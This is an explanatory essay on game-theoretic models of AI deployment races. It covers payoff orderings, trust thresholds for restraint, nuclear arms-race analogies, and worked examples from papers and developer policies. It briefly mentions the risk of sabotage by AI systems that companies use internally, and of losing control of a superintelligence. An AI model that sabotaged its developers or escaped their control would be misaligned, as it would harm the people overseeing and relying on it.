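# AI deployment races: when deploying early pays each actor and harms them all, and when restraint can hold

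## What a deployment race is and what makes an outcome safe

A deployment race is a contest in which companies or states choose when, or how carefully, to release a powerful AI system, and the first to release gains an advantage over the others, such as customers, influence over standards or a military edge. Releasing early leaves less time to test a system and fix its faults, and a faulty system can harm even rivals who held back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out when actors will hold back.

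An actor may release an AI system it thinks too dangerous to release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes in a footnote that the winner of a race could release a system it considers worse than no system at all, but only if it expected the likely alternative, a rival's system, to be even worse. The actors need not be reckless or mistaken about the danger. Each compares its own release with a rival's, and neither can ensure by itself that no system is released.

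AI developers now make this argument about themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, describes a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes a milder version of the argument, saying that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another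 developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

Such statements come from firms with a financial stake in the conclusion. They show that the people in charge find the argument persuasive, but not that it is sound. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that it is, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor and that people racing does not prove otherwise. To settle the question, we have to write down what each actor gets in each case.

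### Four payoffs and the games they make

The simplest model has two actors, each of whom either waits or deploys. Waiting stands for any kind of restraint. Each actor has four possible payoffs, conventionally written T, R, P and S. T, the temptation, is what an actor gets by deploying while its rival waits. R, the reward, is what each gets when both wait. P, the punishment, is what each gets when both deploy. S, the sucker's payoff, is what an actor gets by waiting while its rival deploys.

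*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing language models, includes one in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. If the minister deploys while a rival honours the limits, the minister's country gains a decisive edge in the air (T). If both sides accept limits, they keep rough parity (R). If both deploy, they enter an expensive arms race with a constant risk of misfires (P). If only the minister's country accepts limits, the rival gains regional dominance (S).

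A choice is dominant if it is better for an actor than the alternative, whatever the rival does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither actor would gain by changing only its own choice. Two dominant choices form an equilibrium, but a game can have equilibria without any dominant choice, and most of the disagreement about AI races is about whether they are games of this kind.

Suppose two equal firms each earn 3, leaving damage aside, if both wait or both deploy. If only one deploys, it earns 5 and its rival earns 1. Any deployment also causes damage, which costs each firm the same amount whoever caused it. The table gives one firm's payoffs when the damage is 1 and when it is 3.

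| | Damage 1: rival waits | Damage 1: rival deploys | Damage 3: rival waits | Damage 3: rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | R = 3 | S = 0 | R = 3 | S = −2 |
| Firm deploys | T = 4 | P = 2 | T = 2 | P = 0 |

When damage is 1, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, which defines a prisoner's dilemma. Deploying earns a firm 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival deploys. Deploying is therefore the dominant strategy, so both firms deploy and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both waited.

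With damage of 3, the payoff order is R > T > P > S, and the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each firm now does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both deploy. Both firms prefer the one where both wait.

Two other orderings mark the ends of the range. In deadlock, T > P > R > S: deploying is dominant, and both actors like mutual deployment better than mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma for them to escape. In harmony R is the highest payoff and S exceeds P, which makes waiting dominant. (A fifth game, chicken, has T > R > S > P; each actor wants to do the opposite of the other.)

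A verbal description rarely determines the ordering of the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match the entries of a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games, and each risk that involved strategic interaction fitted about three of them on average. They deliberately made the matching inclusive, which inflates the number. Still, calling something an arms race doesn't settle whether R exceeds T, and the prospects for restraint depend on that.

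In a stag hunt the outcome depends on trust. Let q be the probability that an actor assigns to its rival's waiting. Waiting is then the better bet when

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P,

which, when R exceeds T and P exceeds S, rearranges to q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. In the example with damage of 3 the threshold is 2/3, so a firm that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of waiting will deploy, although both would prefer that neither did. For any damage above 2 the threshold is 2 divided by the damage. It falls as the damage grows and never reaches zero.

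Risk dominance applies the same test at q = 1/2. The risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to wait or deploy. Here, waiting is risk-dominant only when the damage exceeds 4. When the damage is between 2 and 4, mutual restraint is the equilibrium both firms prefer, but a firm with no idea what its rival will do deploys.

Askell and colleagues derive from this inequality five factors that favour cooperation: more trust, a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. Shared damage helps by lowering T and P, but it also makes cooperation harder by lowering S.

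### Three questions about a safe outcome

Saying that a race can end safely may mean any of three things. The first is that mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so actors who reach it have no reason to leave. The second, which is stronger, is that it is the only equilibrium, so they need no luck or trust to get there. The third is that mutual restraint is best for the actors jointly, whether or not they can sustain it. The four games differ in which of these claims hold.

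| Game | Is mutual restraint an equilibrium? | Is it the only one? | Do both prefer it to mutual deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |
| Harmony | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best outcome for the actors is not necessarily the best for anyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, in which firms would all gain by not cutting prices, but customers benefit from the cuts. The public may well benefit when actors hold back unsafe AI, but a model that counts only the racers' payoffs leaves out the public's losses. The social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises the total payoff of all actors, also ignores those losses unless the modeller adds them.

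A region is a set of parameter values, such as levels of damage, for which one of these answers holds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a two-player game whose regions lie along a single line. Unsafe players advance 1.5 steps a round instead of 1 and earn more per round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the players split if they tie. But a winner who played unsafely may lose everything, with a probability that rises with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum m.

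For players who must be always safe or always unsafe, R is 59 and S is 5.4 on average, while T is 121.6 × (1 − m) and P is 68 × (1 − m). When m is below about 0.13, the game is a deadlock, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. From there to 0.515 it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from mutual safety but each does better by being unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921 it is a stag hunt with two equilibria, and safety becomes risk-dominant at about 0.66. Above 0.921, mutual safety is the only equilibrium. A claim that safety prevails once the risk is high enough could therefore refer to a threshold of 0.13, 0.52, 0.66 or 0.92.

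These boundaries also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. When Fernández Domingos and Han add players who copy their rival's last move, mutual safety is no longer an equilibrium at a maximum risk of 0.6, though it is at 0.9. A player can be unsafe once, finish half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and win the prize with almost no risk.

Papers name their regions differently, and the names do not line up.

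- Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, divide the line by equilibrium: racing only at low hazard, racing and pacing both possible at intermediate hazard, pacing only at high hazard.
- Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, names a "suicide region", where competition makes actors deploy although the expected value, adjusted for risk, is negative.
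- *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) has three numbered zones. Safety is collectively preferred in zones I and II but risk-dominant only in zone I, and in zone III unsafe development is both preferred and risk-dominant. Neither boundary marks the point at which mutual safety becomes an equilibrium.

From here on, "safe region" means the set of parameter values for which mutual restraint is an equilibrium, even if other equilibria exist there or a paper uses a different label. It includes both the intermediate and high-hazard regions in Fudenberg and Koh.

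### Damage, asymmetry and coordination

Damage is shared if it falls on every actor, including those who held back, and private if it falls only on the actor who deployed unsafely, as a fine or legal liability does. Who bears the damage matters more than its size. If only the deployer bears the damage of 3 in the two-firm example, T and P stay at 2 and 0, but S rises from −2 to 1. Waiting is then better than deploying whatever the rival does, so the game changes from a stag hunt to harmony. Shared damage of any size cannot cause this change in the example. A firm whose rival deploys suffers the same shared damage whether it deploys or waits, so the damage doesn't affect which choice is better for it.

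Tan uses that cancellation to argue that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find that a large enough shared cost does make mutual restraint stable. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the rival. Abraham and colleagues model two countries choosing at the outset, when the other's restraint is still possible. Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, which corresponds to the columns of the table above in which the rival deploys.

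Asymmetry is any difference between actors in capability, payoffs, exposure to damage or beliefs about safety. Cobben and colleagues leave it out to separate the problem of cooperation from differences in power and information. Real races have many such differences, which can quickly shrink a safe region. If deployment by either firm lowers one firm's payoff by 3 and the other's by 1, the less exposed firm faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and deploys. The more exposed firm would have waited if its rival had, but once its rival deploys, it does better to deploy too.

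A firm acts on the payoffs it believes it faces, so one that thinks the damage is 1 behaves as if it were, even if it is wrong. Askell and colleagues note that a cautious company has less reason to hold back if it expects a less cautious one to do this. One side can also be in deadlock when the other is not. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds that when the chance of disaster is low enough, an actor favoured to win is in this position.

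Coordination is anything that lets actors link their choices: committing in advance, observing each other's actions, punishing breaches, or making an agreement that combines these. How much coordination a race needs depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a promise to wait is ineffective by itself because breaking it raises a firm's payoff by 1. A penalty between 1 and 2 on any firm that deploys turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty above 2 makes waiting dominant.

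A treaty in a stag hunt does not strictly need enforcement, as the LessWrong post observes, but each side must be sure that the other will comply. Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification for that reason, and also because nobody can punish an undetected breach. Anthropic has similarly committed to try to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

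### Development, deployment and adoption

Development makes a system more capable, deployment puts it to use, and adoption is its spread among the people, firms and armies that use it. Models of AI races differ in which of these the actors control. Tan's actors choose when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to develop, and can slow down or stop at any moment. The countries in the RAND model choose a pace of development, and the model combines the gains from development, diffusion and adoption into a single payoff for being first. Abraham and colleagues list this single payoff as a limitation, since the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use.

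Postponing a release does not remove all the risk, because a company can go on training and a system can do harm before any customer sees it. In its policy, Anthropic says the nearest risk of sabotage by AI comes from systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work. Pausing development also leaves some risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, capabilities that already exceed the safety threshold continue to generate risk while the firms pause. In another version, internal capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor risk, until a fixed lag has passed. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

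## Build or pause: nuclear arms races and the prisoner's dilemma

Political scientists modelled arms races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Fearon's review of that work starts with Lewis Richardson, who in 1919 wrote an equation for each side's arms building. A state built faster the more threatened it felt, and the equations did not model this as a choice. After the Second World War, theorists used the prisoner's dilemma to model the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. They represented arms-control agreements with a repeated version, in which each side can respond to the other's past moves.

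In the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen gives a small example of the classical account. Building nuclear weapons costs 1, and a state that has them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each state is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up poorer than if neither had.

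Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the stag hunt as a second model of the same problem. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has two reasons to arm: it can exploit a rival that holds back, and it avoids being exploited itself. In a stag hunt only the second reason remains, but it can be enough. A hunter who will starve without food today may take the hare rather than help hunt the stag, even if he trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether the country could withstand a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought it could, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe almost certain.

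Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" leaves out the same case.

Arms races differ in their payoffs, and the remedy depends on which payoffs apply. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation under different patterns of preferences. It also names four sources of uncertainty that can cause problems even when preferences favour cooperation: states misrepresent their intentions, their intelligence is imperfect, they misread what they see, and they do not fully control their own side.

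### Building weapons and using them

A state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing one, so the decision to build and the decision to attack are separate games. Papenhausen's payoffs for the attack game are based on the assumption that each side can retaliate after being hit, but that striking first weakens the retaliation. If nobody strikes, both get 0. If only one state strikes, it gets −2 because of the retaliation, and its victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, and by the trust formula given earlier, a state should hold its fire if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

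In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how that trust might collapse. Each side fears an attack, fears the other's fear, and so on. Schelling asked whether two rational players could turn a small initial probability of attack into a large one this way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual preference for strict missile limits. A state needs enough missiles to retaliate after a first strike, so a generous limit may be safer than a strict one.

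John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was confident that the nuclear standoff was a prisoner's dilemma (Field, 2014, *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*). He thought a first strike might destroy the enemy's ability or will to retaliate, which meant that a rational, self-interested state should attack at once. Neither superpower did. Field concludes that theories of purely self-interested players are a poor guide to deterrence. Another possible explanation is that von Neumann had the payoffs wrong.

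### The breakout argument

Opponents of an AI treaty say that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is the same action as "firing" it, as the commentator Hunter Ash puts it in a passage Papenhausen quotes. A state that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival's system is running. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

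Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks any AI agreement would be unstable because a state could too easily "break out" by secretly starting a crash programme, and a lead of a few months might be decisive. He argues that the arms-control agreements of the 1980s were stable because they left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating and building more. He compares an AI agreement instead to a world with no nuclear weapons, which he thinks would be unstable. He would rather see the United States and its allies build a lead of perhaps two years, spend some of it on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose.

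The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects the rule of law to make American companies obey a treaty more or less as written, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure the rules were ignored in China. It compares the Chinese violations it predicts to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control.

These arguments mix two motives, which Aschenbrenner names in a single sentence: the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will do the same. Proof that a rival is complying would relieve the fear but leave the incentive in place. It might even strengthen the incentive, since a state gains most by breaking out while its rival complies.

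### When pausing becomes an equilibrium

Papenhausen's model of the AI race separates the two motives. Two equal states each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If the winner of the race keeps control of its system, it gets W and the loser gets −W. If the winner loses control, both get −D. Once anyone builds, the chance of this disaster is q, which earlier stood for trust in a rival. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both get 0. The table gives the four payoffs, with numbers for W = 1 and D = 9.

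| Outcome for one state | Payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, rival pauses (T) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build (P) | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses, rival builds (S) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

When both build, each has an equal chance of winning, so W and −W cancel and only the risk of disaster remains. Against a builder it is always better to build, because P exceeds S by (1 − q)W. Both states also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at any q above zero. What changes with q is the best reply to a rival that pauses. Building is the better reply when

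(1 − q)W − qD > 0, that is, when q < W / (W + D).

Papenhausen calls this boundary q*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q* and a stag hunt above it. At or above q*, a mutual pause is an equilibrium, but so is a mutual race, so a high q makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. q* is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

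The boundary between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, q*, depends on comparing the payoff from building while the rival pauses (T) with the payoff when both pause (R). The rival isn't building in either case, so a state cannot lose to it, and how bad losing would be does not affect q*. Fear of a rival's victory, however strong, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A lead doesn't move the boundary either, since the odds of winning matter only when both sides build.

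But losing does affect how much trust a pause requires. Given these payoffs, pausing is better only if the probability that the rival pauses is at least (1 − q)W / (qD). At q* this equals 1, so a state would have to be certain that its rival will pause. With D = 9W and q at 20 per cent, the required probability is 44 per cent. It rises to 62 per cent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. A q just above q* therefore makes a pause possible but not necessarily likely. For D = 9W, pausing becomes risk-dominant only when q exceeds about 18 per cent.

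One important simplification is Papenhausen's assumption that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so a second project adds no danger. If each of two projects had an independent chance q of ending in disaster, each side would do better to pause once q exceeded W/D, even if the other side built. With D at 9, that threshold is about 11 per cent, barely above q*, and beyond it a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. Papenhausen accepts in the comments on the post that dropping the assumption would have this kind of effect.

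The chance of disaster in the model is also the same whether one state builds or both do, but Aschenbrenner thinks a tight race is much more dangerous than a comfortable lead. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent when one state builds alone and 20 per cent when both race. Building alone is then worth 0.50, and pausing alone (−1.40) is better than racing (−1.80), so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken. Jervis described this shift, which happens when a breakdown of cooperation becomes the worst outcome for both sides. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

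### The trust dilemma and the moratorium

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a different argument to conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, without defending, the premises of those who favour a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue from these premises that a race is very dangerous for the state that enters it. Rivals that can steal its research keep pace, and rivals that can't have a reason to attack its data centres before the project is finished. An advantage over every other military would require an extremely rapid jump in capability, and control of the system is hardest to keep during such a jump. Whoever controlled the system would also have the same advantage over their own country's institutions.

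In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches the text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

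Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that China will build it with 20 per cent probability if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would pause only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The required trust is nine-tenths here but a ninth in the earlier example, because the two examples differ in how much worse racing alone is than mutual restraint. The case for light verification therefore holds only if building is very dangerous even for a state with no competitor.

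*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in capability and works out when a moratorium is in a state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). Both sides lose C in a catastrophe. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. Racing raises the odds of winning, and how much depends on how uncertain the technology is. At the lower of the paper's two uncertainty levels, a racing state beats an equally capable pausing one 82 per cent of the time.

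The paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when C is above the lower threshold, and prefers to pause even if its rival races when C is above the higher one. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below 1.6, which the paper calls Preemption. The game is a stag hunt between the thresholds (Trust), and a mutual pause is the only equilibrium above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then improves a state's chances less.

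Unequal states can also end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. If a leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both sides make the same choice, the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, racing is worth the risk for the laggard, and the leader still does better to pause.

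Safe Harmony depends on what counts as a pause. In this model a mutual pause still ends with one side winning safely, and a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a ban. If a paused state could not win against a racing one, racing would be the best reply to racing at any C, and Safe Harmony would disappear. A mutual pause between equals could then hold only if C were above 2.3. Relative to the 0.5 that a mutual pause is worth to each state, the loss from catastrophe at that threshold is 5.7 times the gain from winning, the same ratio that Papenhausen's boundary requires when q is 15 per cent. The two models therefore agree when "pause" means a full stop, and in neither is a moratorium safe without trust.

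Roussel and colleagues list several limits of their model. States choose once, between two options, and the race ends when one of them wins. The harm from a catastrophe is an objective number that both sides know, and each country acts as a single rational player, with no elections or internal rivalries. With more than two competitors, pausing would probably be rational under a narrower range of conditions. Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races* also finds that adding even a third state makes arms control far harder, although pausing can still be rational for all the states if some of them would gain by forming a coalition.

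Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023, though they describe the room for one as limited at present. Their evidence shows that concern has grown, but not how large any government thinks C is. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

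### Estimates, trust and the value of winning

The stag hunt describes the real race only if the people who decide believe that q is above their own q*. Papenhausen points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more, that Sam Altman of OpenAI calls it "not zero", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it probably non-negligible. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. Most of this evidence is about company heads, though the model's players may equally be governments. An estimate of q is also not enough on its own, because q* depends on D relative to W. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent is exactly on the boundary if they think disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. The fact that these companies go on building is consistent with the model, because an actor in a stag hunt also builds if it expects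 the others to.

Restraint requires both states to believe the danger is high, just as it required both firms to be exposed to damage. With D at 9 for both, a state that puts q at 5 per cent builds whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts q at 20 per cent, knowing this, builds too. Each state must therefore be above its boundary and have reason to think the other is as well. Aschenbrenner doubts that it would help if both governments took the danger seriously, since they would also see how much military power was at stake. In the model, q and W would rise together, and whether the states crossed the boundary would depend on which rose faster.

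The charge that China would cheat also rests on an assumption about payoffs. Above the boundary, a government that expected its rival to comply would only hurt itself by cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy must therefore suppose that Beijing sees too small a danger, or too big a prize, for the game to be a stag hunt. That may be true, and a rival cannot easily find out. Inspection helps with this problem, and Jervis thought it worked best where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It can relieve immediate worries and warn of coming danger, but it cannot guarantee that a state's intentions will not change. Jervis also recommended breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. The breakout argument is strongest against this remedy, because dividing the bargain may be impossible if one undetected project can decide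 the outcome.

A commenter on Papenhausen's post objected that the gain from winning might exceed the harm from disaster, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. If W were three times D, q* would be 75 per cent. The commenter added that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry. Papenhausen replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, are not considering life extension. The commenter expected them to start considering it at about the same time as they take extinction seriously, which would raise W just as they began to consider q.

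Other writers think W is smaller than supporters of racing suppose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung (also a co-author of Roussel's) and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that supporters overestimate the private benefits and underestimate the risks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to doubt that even a superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon. Command systems can be cut off from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. If that is right, the winner's prize is smaller and q* is lower. It would also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a rival that keeps its deterrent has less reason to bomb a data centre.

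## Two countries choosing whether to accelerate

In Papenhausen's model, nobody builds superintelligence if both states pause. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Their only choice is between Baseline and Accelerated development, and a country that accelerates puts less effort into reducing risks. Both countries choose once and at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice beforehand.

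The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at Baseline still comes first with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c once AGI arrives, even if the country that stayed at Baseline develops it first. The loss c represents harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

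Restraint in this model means developing AGI carefully, not banning it. If both countries choose Baseline, they still compete, and one of them ends up with AGI.

### The boundary

When both countries choose Baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating alone therefore changes its payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

Let k = (0.5 − x)(A − B). A country gains k on average by raising its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, and its rival loses the same amount. The table gives the payoffs for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so k = 16.

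| One country's payoff | Formula | c = 10 | c = 20 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Baseline (R) | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone (T) | (A + B)/2 + k − c | 66 | 56 | 36 |
| Both accelerate (P) | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| It alone stays at Baseline (S) | (A + B)/2 − k − c | 34 | 24 | 4 |

If k exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If c exceeds k, as it does at c = 20 and c = 40, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt. The earlier example of two firms has the same structure, with k = 2.

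In the example, winning is worth 80 more than losing, but accelerating only raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. That increase is worth 16, so restraint is the better choice if the harm from accelerating is greater than 16. Abraham and colleagues summarise the result as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of accelerating, which could be read as requiring the harm to exceed the full 80.

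How bad it is to lose matters here because a Baseline rival wins half the time. It does not affect the build-or-pause boundary in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, where a rival that pauses cannot win. Making second place less bad lowers k. If B rises from 20 to 60, perhaps because the winner agrees to share the technology, k falls to 8 and restraint becomes an equilibrium even at c = 10. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same effect. The gap between A and B may also be modest to begin with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers.

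Abraham and colleagues do not estimate k or c. They cite estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year for the rewards of AI, but these are worldwide totals, whereas k depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser.

### A safe equilibrium can be fragile

When c exceeds k, mutual Baseline development and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. At c = 20, a country loses 4 if it alone abandons mutual Baseline development and 16 if it alone abandons mutual acceleration. Abraham and colleagues nonetheless describe the two equilibria as equally stable.

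Putting the payoffs into the trust formula shows that a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival will hold back with probability above k/c. Abraham and colleagues do not derive this rule. The threshold is 80 per cent at c = 20 and 40 per cent at c = 40. Restraint is risk-dominant only when c exceeds 2k, or 32 in the example. When c is between 16 and 32, the safe equilibrium exists, but a country with no idea what its rival will do accelerates.

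Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates averts no damage, and it loses k because it is less likely to win. The damage therefore cancels out of the country's choice, as it does in Tan's argument.

This result depends on assuming that both countries lose c even when the careful one wins. Suppose instead that they lose c only if an accelerating country wins, which is closer to how Roussel and colleagues treat a catastrophe. A country that holds back against an accelerating rival then has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the damage. With the same A, B and x, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when c exceeds about 23. This threshold is higher than before because a lone accelerator sometimes loses and does no harm. But when c exceeds about 53, restraint is better whatever the rival does, so mutual acceleration is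 no longer an equilibrium. Whether a large enough danger can end a race by itself therefore depends on whether a careful winner can prevent the damage.

### Choosing again each round

Countries revise their plans as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose repeatedly. In each round, with probability p, AGI does not arrive and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both chose Baseline and D if both accelerated. If only one accelerated, it gets F and the other gets E. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

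On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives, or nine rounds if p is 0.9. If each country must pick one pace and keep it throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − F) > k.

Abraham and colleagues say a high p makes cooperation easier because interim returns then count for more, but this holds only if C exceeds F, meaning that careful development brings higher returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. C could exceed F if haste caused accidents and a public backlash. But a country that accelerates alone may also have better products to sell long before AGI. Suppose C is 3 and F is 4. With c = 20 and p = 0.9, the left side of the condition is 11, below the 16 it needs to exceed, so the long wait removes an equilibrium that existed in the one-shot game.

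The prospects improve if countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both choose Baseline until either accelerates, and after that both accelerate in every round. A country that accelerates first now has the advantage for only one round. Rearranged, the condition for restraint is

c + [p²/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)k + p(F − C).

The right side is the gain from accelerating first. If AGI arrives in that round, the country gains k, and if not, it receives F instead of C. The left side is the loss. The country loses c whenever AGI arrives, and its interim return falls from C to D in each later round without AGI. The table applies this to c = 10, a value that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, and to interim returns of C = 3, D = 2, E = 1 and F = 4.

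| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Gain from accelerating first | Loss from accelerating first | Can grim trigger sustain restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 18.1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 10.1 | No |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 10.0 | No |

Restraint is an equilibrium here whenever p is above about 0.38. If the countries had to fix their pace in advance, it would not be an equilibrium for any value of p. This result doesn't require interim returns to depend on the countries' choices. If they didn't, the condition would be c > (1 − p)k, which holds for c = 10 when p exceeds 0.375. Repetition still doesn't guarantee restraint, because accelerating in every round is also an equilibrium.

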